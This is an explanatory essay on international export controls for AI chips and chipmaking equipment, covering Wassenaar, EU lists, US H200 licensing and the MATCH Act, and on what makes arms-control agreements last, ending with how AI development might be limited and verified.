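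Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV machines, so they make AI chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which is slow and wasteful. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites industry insiders who think only about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%. At that rate, a factory has to process twice as much silicon per usable chip.

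The ten suppliers in the model all sold the same thing. Companies in the chip industry mostly sell different things that a chipmaker needs together, so one country can sometimes stop production alone. For example, no Japanese machine can replace a Dutch EUV machine. But a finished chip no longer depends on those machines, so once the United States lets Nvidia sell an H200 to a Chinese company, the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines makes no difference to that chip. The refusal still matters for later production, because a chip adds only its own computing power, while an EUV machine can make chips for years.

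### Going around the Russian veto

Even in ordinary times, the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can take up to three years to add a technology to their control list, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia could veto its own removal. Russia also has good reason to stay, since membership lets it block controls that would hurt it.

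Other members responded by adding the blocked items to their national lists. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Japan introduced or extended controls on semiconductors or the equipment for making them. Britain wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system", and Japan wanted to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement". Norway introduced its own controls that October and pointed out that they would work only if as many countries as possible did the same.

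Because goods move freely within the European Union, separate national lists let an exporter send an item from a member state that controlled it to one that didn't, then sell it abroad from there. Changing the EU's common list could close this gap, but Akin Gump's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* explains that the European Commission may change that list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the export control regimes or by treaty. Russia therefore seemed able to veto changes to European law.

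On 23 May 2025 the EU member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the European Commission (2025). The Commission blamed Russia's behaviour for the difficulty of reaching agreement. Although the arrangement had not adopted these controls, the member states' commitments gave the Commission the legal basis to add a group of EU-only entries later that year, covering quantum computers and very powerful chips, among other items.

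National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that the chip entries use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 performing 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,800. The 2025 entries cover any chip with a TPP of at least 6,000.

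An update that took effect on 20 November 2026 also covers data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts made with an advanced manufacturing process. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 7.5, so exporters need a licence. If the area were 600 square millimetres, the density would be 5 and they wouldn't need one. The density test covers compact chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

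American rules have used the same two figures, 1,600 and 5.92, since October 2023, so the Europeans have moved towards the American standard. The 2026 update also added equipment that chipmakers use alongside EUV machines, such as tools for inspecting the masks that carry circuit patterns.

Wassenaar Arrangement members, including Russia, still agree on some changes. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports new or clearer entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic materials, and the removal of some underwater lights and temperature sensors. Many of the changes that the EU adopted from the export control regimes in 2026 relaxed controls, especially on industrial lasers. One of the clearest exceptions came from the Australia Group, which doesn't include Russia and which tightened its limit on machines that build DNA. That exception fits the view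 that the Russian veto, rather than a general loss of interest in new controls, is delaying updates to the Wassenaar list.

SIPRI notes that members have also used Wassenaar meetings to discuss controls on chips and quantum computers that they later adopted on their own. Proposals to replace the arrangement have attracted little support. Russia has kept much of the new technology off the list, but the other members still find the forum useful.

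### A reward for matching controls

The United States responded by rewarding countries that adopted the same controls. On 6 September 2024 the Commerce Department expanded its restrictions on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other technologies. It also created a licence exception that lets companies export a controlled item without applying for a licence if the destination country has an equivalent control. Japan, Australia and nine European countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies. A government that controlled quantum computers but not chipmaking equipment would get easier trade only in quantum computers, so it had a commercial reason to adopt the remaining controls.

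Russia can't veto this arrangement, and governments can act in months instead of years. But the United States alone decides which foreign controls count as equivalent. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* also describes how differences between national lists fragmented the rules, which is hardest on small companies that sell in several countries.

A consensus list can also influence countries outside the arrangement. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel don't belong to Wassenaar but have adopted similar controls. CSIS reports that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. Countries with weak oversight have less reason to follow rules agreed by a small group of American partners than a list that India, Turkey and South Africa also accept.

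National controls are also easier to abandon. Any Wassenaar member can block the removal of an entry, much as the United States kept communications equipment on CoCom's list in 1959. But a government that has put a chip on its national list can remove it on its own. The EU list offers more protection, because the Commission must propose a change and the European Parliament and the Council can object.

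### From the 2022 ban to licensed sales

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, as well as the work American citizens could do for Chinese chipmakers. Vaughan and Feng (2022), in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, doubted that American allies would form a new CoCom against China, because they traded far more with China than they had with the Soviet Union, and many felt less threatened by China.

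The allies did join the United States in controlling equipment. ASML had sold China no EUV machines since 2019 because the Dutch government would not license their export. In 2023, after talks with Washington, the Netherlands extended its controls to the most advanced DUV machines, and Japan restricted a range of chipmaking equipment.

American policy on the chips themselves then changed several times. Nvidia had designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay within the American limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, and in July it said it would grant them. Nvidia later agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In December President Donald Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times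 the H20's TPP.

The Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026. Officials would no longer refuse exports of the H200 and similar chips by default, and would consider each application individually. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States, and its exports could not reduce those customers' supply. Laboratories in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China, and a 25% tariff applied when the chips entered the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned.

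The change resembled the American decision on drones, but the United States had set the rules on AI chips itself, and Wassenaar members had agreed on no guideline to refuse such sales. Washington could therefore loosen its rules without reinterpreting anything its partners had agreed to.

### What Washington allowed and what China received

By May 2026 the United States had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Approved companies could buy up to 75,000 chips, or 750,000 in all if that limit applied to each company.

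Most of the chips that Nvidia later shipped didn't reach their users either. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips were already past the limit that the United States once enforced, and the Chinese government was keeping them from their buyers. At the speed assumed earlier, 600,000 H200s could complete 600 training runs of 10^24 operations in a month.

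Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That figure covers the whole Hopper family, including the H200, for which the company did not publish a separate total. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese companies could also use American chips without an export licence by renting computing power from data centres abroad. The United States moved to restrict this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere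 if they know it will give a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials feared chips would be diverted. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American companies' data centres can qualify for an exclusion.

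Smuggling is harder to measure. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese AI models, suggesting that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show how many chips the developers had or whether the chips were in China. Still, official sales probably understate how much American computing power Chinese companies have used.

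### The case for selling some chips, and the case against

Supporters of limited sales argue that a complete ban helps Chinese chipmakers, because companies that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve its chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seem to have hoped to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency while still denying it the newest chips.

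For that to work, Chinese companies have to buy American chips instead of Chinese ones, and Beijing has tried to prevent this. It encouraged companies to use domestic processors, and regulators considered letting them import H200s only if they also invested in Chinese chips. Under that rule, imported chips would add to China's computing power without taking many customers from Huawei. The Chinese government was reportedly also worried that the H200s, which had to pass through the United States, might contain hidden vulnerabilities. A government with that worry is unlikely to let its companies become dependent on American chips.

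Opponents of the sales think China is short of advanced chips, so each imported chip allows some AI work that China couldn't otherwise do. China's manufacturing problems support this view. An analyst quoted by the Hindustan Times said Chinese chipmakers could not shrink their circuits any further with the tools they had. When the United States restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that the foreign computing power was hard to replace.

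Huawei's chip sales would help settle the argument. If its customers bought fewer of its chips when H200s became available, the Americans were right that limited sales could hold back a Chinese rival. If Huawei still sold every chip it could make, the H200s added to the supply of chips without displacing Huawei's.

The revenue argument is weak for Nvidia, at least on recent figures, because licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in October. It is much stronger for equipment makers. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and Tokyo Electron and the American company Applied Materials depend on China even more. These companies use the money for the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese rivals.

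Controls may also help those rivals directly. Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under 10% in 2021 to over 25% in 2026. The controls probably contributed, but they can't account for the whole increase, because Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry before they began.

### Washington pulls back from meetings and asks allies for more

Since 2025 the United States has participated less in the routine work of coordinating export controls. SIPRI reports that in March 2025 the Commerce Department limited staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced contact with foreign officials. The United States has also treated export controls as negotiable in trade talks with China, so its allies can't be sure that a US restriction they copy will still be in force a year later.

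Members of Congress nonetheless want the allies to do more. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would direct American officials to negotiate with allied governments over equipment that allied companies can still sell to China, including nearly all the DUV machines that the Dutch controls leave out.

Under the Senate version, the officials would have 150 days to get comparable controls and could extend the talks by up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign equipment itself (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The United States claims the power to do this because many foreign machines contain American parts or depend on American technology.

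Bills to restrict chip technology had made little progress in Congress for more than a year, until a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to the company's sales in China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. They also attached a bill to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and another to require a way of tracking advanced chips abroad. None of these measures was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

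The negotiators softened one part of the MATCH Act. ASML and other companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned them from doing so. ASML's engineers keep these machines running, so a ban could have reduced production at Chinese factories within months. It could also have given ASML's local staff and data to a Chinese competitor, according to one lithography specialist.

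The Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On a visit to Beijing in November, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said his government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

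### Have the allies loosened their own controls?

The Netherlands has not followed the United States in loosening controls on China. It expanded its restrictions on chipmaking equipment in September 2024, before the American exemptions, and kept them afterwards. The EU's November 2026 additions also apply to Dutch exporters.

The timing of those additions is the best evidence that the American exemptions did not lead to widespread departures. On 15 April 2026, three months after the United States eased its rule on the H200, the EU member states told the Commission that they had accepted the new commitments. The governments could have used the American decision as a reason to wait.

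But an entry on a control list only means that exporters need a licence, and the list doesn't show how many licences governments grant. It also doesn't cover machines below the threshold. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, even as the Dutch tightened their controls. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The limit survived, but Chinese companies bought a lot of equipment it didn't cover.

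The other suppliers provide less evidence. Japan's trade ministry warned in April 2024 that the export control framework was "at a turning point", and Japan extended its controls that September. South Korea was not among the eleven countries that first qualified for the American licence exception, though it chaired the Wassenaar plenary in 2026. Taiwan began to require licences for exports to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in June 2025, a month before Washington allowed H20 sales to resume.

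None of these facts shows how the three governments responded to the American exemptions. Taiwan is an especially poor test because TSMC, its largest chipmaker, makes the H200 for Nvidia. TSMC therefore benefits when the United States approves a sale to China, whatever Taiwan's own policy would have been.

### Conviction and pressure

Some of the Dutch controls clearly began with American pressure. During Trump's first term, an ASML EUV machine was due to go to a Chinese customer, and the United States could not block the sale because the machine contained too few American parts. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, American officials shared an intelligence assessment, and the machine was never shipped. This account is from Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter piece in favor of leaving such bargaining to the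 president. But Vaughan and Feng also credit the Trump administration with persuading the Dutch, and Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies* attributes the restrictions on ASML to American pressure.

The EU's own additions look more like a choice. They covered quantum computers, 3D printing for explosives and other items that had little to do with the dispute over ASML. The Europeans adopted them after American officials had cut back their contacts, and mainly cited the Russian veto and the need for the same rules throughout the single market. According to Holland High Tech, the Commission also wanted to stop individual member states from facing outside pressure alone.

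The Europeans, however, chose controls that apply to sensitive technology wherever it goes, and CSIS found them wary of controls that explicitly target China. They may agree that an exporter should need permission to sell an advanced chip or an EUV tool, and still disagree with Washington about how many Chinese companies should be allowed to buy one.

Governments can also keep controls out of self-interest. If an ally drops an equivalent control, its companies may lose easier access to American technology. An ally may also keep controls so that it can make its own licensing decisions. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its controls to two older ASML machines and took over licensing them from the United States, regaining some authority over its own exports.

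Telling these motives apart would require seeing what the allies did if the United States stopped both pressing and rewarding them. The reduced contact since 2025 was only a partial test, because Congress kept up the pressure over equipment and the licence exception still offered a benefit. The EU's list would probably survive the loss of both pressure and rewards, since its members agreed to it for their own reasons. The Dutch limits on DUV machines are less certain to survive, given how much ASML earns in China.

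The MATCH Act could make this harder to find out. If the United States restricted more ASML machines under its own law, China would lose access to them whether or not the Dutch agreed. But those restrictions would last only as long as Washington wanted them. In 2025 Trump agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of listed Chinese companies. If a president made a similar deal over chipmaking equipment, only machines that the Dutch had restricted under their own law would still need a Dutch licence.

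## Which features of a technology and an agreement make limits last?

Battleships are easy to tell apart from cargo ships, and a shipyard can't hide one for the years it takes to build. The naval powers could therefore limit battleships in 1922 without inspecting one another's shipyards, while talks on limiting air and land forces failed. Research on what makes a technology easy to limit has mostly examined why states agree to limits rather than why those limits last. The naval treaties were easy to check, but they still ended once Japan wanted a larger fleet. How long a limit lasts also depends on the agreement's terms, which affect what a member gains or loses by leaving.

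### Telling military use from civilian use

In a 2023 article, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe sort technologies by distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert civilian versions. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. States need closer inspection to detect cheating when military and civilian uses look alike, but inspection reveals more about a country's other military capabilities when the technology is widely used. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check for armed drones also learns how many drones of every kind the country could build in a war.

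Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Some technologies changed category over time, so the test covered 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. The superpowers agreed limits on both. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States limited many of them, with restricted inspections or none. |
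| **Military use hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States limited some, and accepted intrusive inspections for nuclear plants. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and, since 1970, satellites. States agreed almost no limits. |

The best evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from military ones, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons from orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and three rounds of talks on such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

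Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets between the 1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted to inspect both programmes before it would agree to freeze missile numbers, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos and looked quite different from space launchers. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles.

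*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) credits better spy satellites for the same success. Both explanations could be right, since the satellites took the pictures and the silos made those pictures easy to interpret. But the episode is weaker evidence for either explanation if the other also accounts for it.

The Biological Weapons Convention fits awkwardly with Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Biotechnology is widely used, and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, so the theory predicts that states would fail to agree on a limit. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention in their favour because its members can't verify compliance, but that is generous to the theory, since nearly every state has joined. The Soviet biological weapons programme does suggest, though, that such a treaty can retain members more easily than it can make them comply.

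### What inspectors learn besides

More inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it often reveals military secrets too, and that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm, and another would respond with war or an arms race if it couldn't be sure that the first wasn't arming.

An example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off can rule out a deal. The disputed issues are worth 100. If the two states fight before either has armed, the suspected state gets 30, the inspecting state gets 60 and the conflict destroys the other 10. If the suspected state builds a new weapon, it can get 70. An attempt to build one reduces its payoff by 1 and has a 20% chance of success.

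An attempt is therefore worth 0.2 × (70 − 30) − 1 = 7. Under a deal, the suspected state can receive at most 10 for its restraint, the amount that fighting would destroy. It loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, because everybody then knows about the weapon, or if the attempt fails and somebody detects it. If *d* is the probability that a failed attempt is detected, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*). This loss must be at least 7 to deter cheating, so *d* must be at least 62.5%. If spies and satellites would detect only 30% of attempts, the states need inspections.

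But the suspected state could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would be worth 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 − 1 = 37 to it. The inspecting state could fight and get 60. A deal has to give each state at least that much, which leaves only 3 of the 100. A deal is therefore possible only if what the inspectors learn would shift the outcome of a war in their own state's favour by at most 3. Suppose that each extra ten percentage points of detection also reveals secrets worth 2 in a war. Raising detection from 30% to 62.5% would then reveal secrets worth 6.5, which is too much for a deal. If each ten points revealed secrets worth only 0.5, the total would be about 1.6 and a deal could work.

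Without the trade-off, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting the weapon, because the states can add inspectors until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument against official records and histories from three settings that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. In Iraq in the 1990s, one security office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who searched his palaces would have learned how to reach him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

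*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as an example of negotiators reducing the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The paper also describes a device that measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside.

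That treaty's later history suggests that terms which help states reach a deal can make the deal harder to keep. Inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years, to limit what each side learned. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and neither side still had the right to inspect the other's bases. Inspections might not have settled the dispute, because inspectors can't tell a missile's range by looking at it, but the members had given up their best means of trying.

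Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, though, and American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. Better satellites and more open societies also help, because they let other states learn more without sending anyone.

### Who else can supply it

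Limits on supply usually work better when few states can provide the technology. Only one company makes EUV machines, so the Dutch government can keep them from China by refusing that company's licence applications. The Tin Council, by contrast, could not control producers outside it.

Concentrated supply strengthens a limit against outsiders but makes it more vulnerable to its own members. In the ten-supplier model, if each member holds 10% of supply and one leaves, the other nine still withhold 90%, and each gets 9 − 3 = 6 by holding back. If one member holds 80% and leaves, the rest can withhold only 20%, and each gets 2 − 3 = −1 by holding back, so they should give up the limit too.

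Outside suppliers don't always undermine a limit. Sweden and Switzerland could have sold the Soviet bloc much of what CoCom withheld, but they cooperated informally because they had little wish to quarrel with the United States. Chinese drone makers, by contrast, had strong reasons to sell to the Middle Eastern governments that the United States refused to supply. Whether outsiders want to sell a technology therefore matters as much as whether they can make it. A long embargo can also create new suppliers, as it has with Chinese makers of chip tools.

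### Escape clauses

Governments can't foresee, when they sign an agreement, how much pressure they will face to break it. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in a 2001 article on trade institutions that an escape clause can solve this problem by letting a member accept a penalty, suspend its obligations for a while, and then resume them.

Rosendorff and Milner conclude that the penalty for using an escape clause has to be high enough to discourage routine use and low enough to keep members from leaving. Suppose a government loses 1 unit by complying in an ordinary year, 8 by complying in a bad year, and 7 by quitting for good. Without an escape clause, it quits in the first bad year. If it can suspend compliance for a year at a penalty of 5, it does so in bad years and complies in the others. It would suspend compliance every year if the penalty were 0.5, and quit in the first bad year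 if the penalty were 7.5.

This argument rests on a model of trade agreements in which governments that temporarily raise tariffs owe their partners compensation. The naval treaty of 1936 is probably the best example from arms control, since its escalator clause kept three powers in the treaty after Japan had gone. Members gave up almost nothing when they used CoCom's 1956 exceptions for China, and they kept using them until little of the limit remained.

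Escape clauses suit tariffs better than limits on technology. A government that raises a tariff in a bad year can lower it again afterward and leave its partners roughly where they were. But it can't take back a reactor design it has sold, and a weapon built while the clause was in use still exists afterward. A government using an escape clause from technology limits would therefore have to compensate the other members for a lasting loss, which may be more than any government could provide.

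### Withdrawal and notice

States are more willing to sign an agreement with a withdrawal clause because they know they can leave. The notice period gives the other members time to negotiate or prepare. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau examined notice periods in 86 international agreements. By Finke's reading of their data, a four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile, so most of the agreements require longer notice.

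Arms treaties often require less notice of withdrawal than other agreements, because a government that thinks its survival is at stake won't promise to wait for long. A state can leave the NPT or the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice, and New START had the same period. The Paris Agreement requires a year's notice and does not allow it to be given during the first three years. Members therefore get the shortest warning in some of the treaties where a departure is most dangerous.

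The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has stricter withdrawal terms. A state must give twelve months' notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. Such terms can bind only states that join, and every state with nuclear weapons has refused to sign the treaty, though mainly for reasons other than the withdrawal clause.

A notice period also protects the other members only if the one leaving can't use the time to prepare. In 2024 Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, was one or two weeks, much shorter than the three months' notice the NPT requires. The NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment, so a member can do most of the enrichment for a weapon under inspection before announcing that it is leaving. In that case, a limit on what members may do before giving notice would help more than a longer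 notice period.

### Making it expensive to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the CFCs then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. A country outside the treaty could have kept producing CFCs and taken business from the members. To prevent this, members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing refrigerators and other products containing these chemicals. Members exempted non-members that could show they were keeping to the limits.

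When members of an agreement refuse to trade the affected goods with non-members, the harm to a country outside depends on how many others have joined. Suppose a country saves 3 a year by staying outside, and its trade in those goods is worth 10 a year if it can trade with everyone. If members make up 20% of its market, staying outside costs it 2, so it should stay out. If they make up 60%, staying outside costs it 6, so it should join. Joining pays once members exceed 30% of the market, and each new member raises the cost for those still outside. The economist Scott Barrett made this argument about a tipping point in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

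The same arithmetic applies when a powerful member leaves. If a state with 40% of the market left an agreement that every state had joined, the members' share would fall to 60%, and the rest would still do better by staying. If a state with 35% followed it, the share would fall to 25%, and the penalty would be too small to keep any of the remaining members in.

All 198 parties to the parent treaty have joined the Montreal Protocol, and none has left. Its restrictions on trade with non-members probably helped. South Korea, a growing exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, and accounts of the treaty often attribute this to the restrictions. But companies also found substitutes for CFCs sooner than many had expected, and a fund set up in 1990 paid for developing members to convert their factories. Members also had little to lose by punishing outsiders, since import bans protected their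 own manufacturers from cheaper competitors.

A trade penalty is much less likely to keep a state in an agreement if the other members value its market more than the agreement. The United States had such a market when it left the Iran nuclear agreement.

Outsiders can also receive benefits meant for members. Civil nuclear trade was meant to reward states that gave up nuclear weapons, until the Nuclear Suppliers Group opened that trade to India. Trade measures also do nothing about a member that cheats in secret. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They detected the rise by measuring the air, without inspecting any factories. Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

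### Thresholds on a timetable

A fixed technical limit goes out of date, as CoCom's limits on computers did. Members of the Montreal Protocol have to review their limits at least every four years. A two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change then binds every member without a new treaty. No single member can veto a change, as Russia has done in Wassenaar. Members used this procedure to turn a planned 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out.

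Being easy to revise helps a limit last only if members revise it for the right reasons. The United States kept raising its limits on computer exports after the Cold War, at least once on thin evidence, according to Congress's auditor. Those limits became more expensive to keep as ordinary machines got faster, whereas CFC limits became cheaper to tighten as substitutes spread. When a limit is becoming more expensive to keep, regular reviews give exporters repeated chances to ask for a looser one. Finke argues similarly that an agreement's fixed end date lets companies prepare and lobby around that date.

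### Does high compliance mean that a treaty works?

In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally mean to keep the treaties they sign, because they negotiated the terms to suit their interests and because reconsidering every commitment each time it applied would take a lot of effort. They blamed most violations on vague wording, on governments that lacked the means to comply, and on the time that large changes take. Threats do little about these problems, so they thought members should share information, settle disputes about meaning and help states that struggle to comply.

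George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign treaties that require little change. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A country that planned to build 12 ships will comply with a limit of 15 without changing its plans. A limit of 8 may lead to some cheating but still produce a much smaller fleet. However, a deeper limit makes cheating more rewarding, so members need a heavier punishment to deter it.

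Members of the Montreal Protocol used both help and pressure to get Russia to stop producing CFCs. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours said they could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending production. Their economies had collapsed, and they lacked the means to comply. The other members arranged money to help close Russia's factories and restricted where Russia could export the chemicals. Production stopped in 2000.

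The Chayeses' remedies help less when a limit requires a great power to give up a lot. Great powers rarely lack money or officials, and the United States did not leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty over a misunderstanding of its text. Consultation can still keep a dispute from leading to open retaliation. Downs and his colleagues would want a punishment as large as the gain from breaking the limit, but few states are able to impose one on a great power. By their reasoning, limits that require a great power to give up a lot should be rare, and should last mainly where a rival can respond in kind.

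NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, warns that managing problems can keep an agreement in force after the limit has failed. It argues that Washington has often avoided confronting violations to protect the process, and has kept to agreements long after its opponents stopped. The American response to the Soviet biological programme does not fit this pattern well, because Washington publicly accused the Soviet Union and had its own reasons to stay in the treaty. But the warning is fair for any treaty whose members count meetings and signatures as success.

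### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe rank AI among the hardest technologies to limit. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, and any sign of their purpose may be deep in the code. Governments would hesitate to show that code to inspectors because similar AI will be used in much of their armed forces and economy. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

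Fujimoto and Benz are also cautious. Nuclear inspectors can measure physical things like neutrons, but nobody has a comparable test for what an AI system might do. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate. In the preliminary paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) goes further and rates AI harder to control than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on all eight dimensions compared. Dasdan counts low barriers to entry among the difficulties. This is plausible for copying software, but much less so for training the most advanced systems, which takes thousands of scarce chips.

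Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that limits on AI in general would probably fail. They think a limit on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, has better prospects. Building it would require enormous data centres that satellites could see, which would distinguish the project from most civilian AI work. The economy also doesn't depend on superintelligence yet, because nobody has built it.

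Vaynman and Volpe's cases don't settle this disagreement, because they left out technologies that can't be weapons by themselves, such as microprocessors. A compute cap would also avoid part of the problem they describe. It would restrict large training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not have to separate military from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments between the wars could similarly have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but their economies needed vehicles too much. A cap on the largest training runs would cost far less, at least until much of the economy depends on such runs.

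Finding a large data centre is easier than proving what it does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections as ways to find hidden sites, but warns that these might miss an underwater centre or one with very good security. Whistleblowers and chip tracking could still work if a state split its training among small sites. However, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors inside a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. A ban on large unmonitored sites would therefore be much easier to enforce than a rule that allows such sites but bans certain training at them.

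Governments can reveal less to inspectors by keeping training sites away from other secret work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends against building AI data centres on sensitive military sites. It also favours data centres that do only AI work, partly because other heavy computing would make checks based on electricity use less reliable. Katzke and Futerman would likewise keep training clusters apart from the chips that run military AI.

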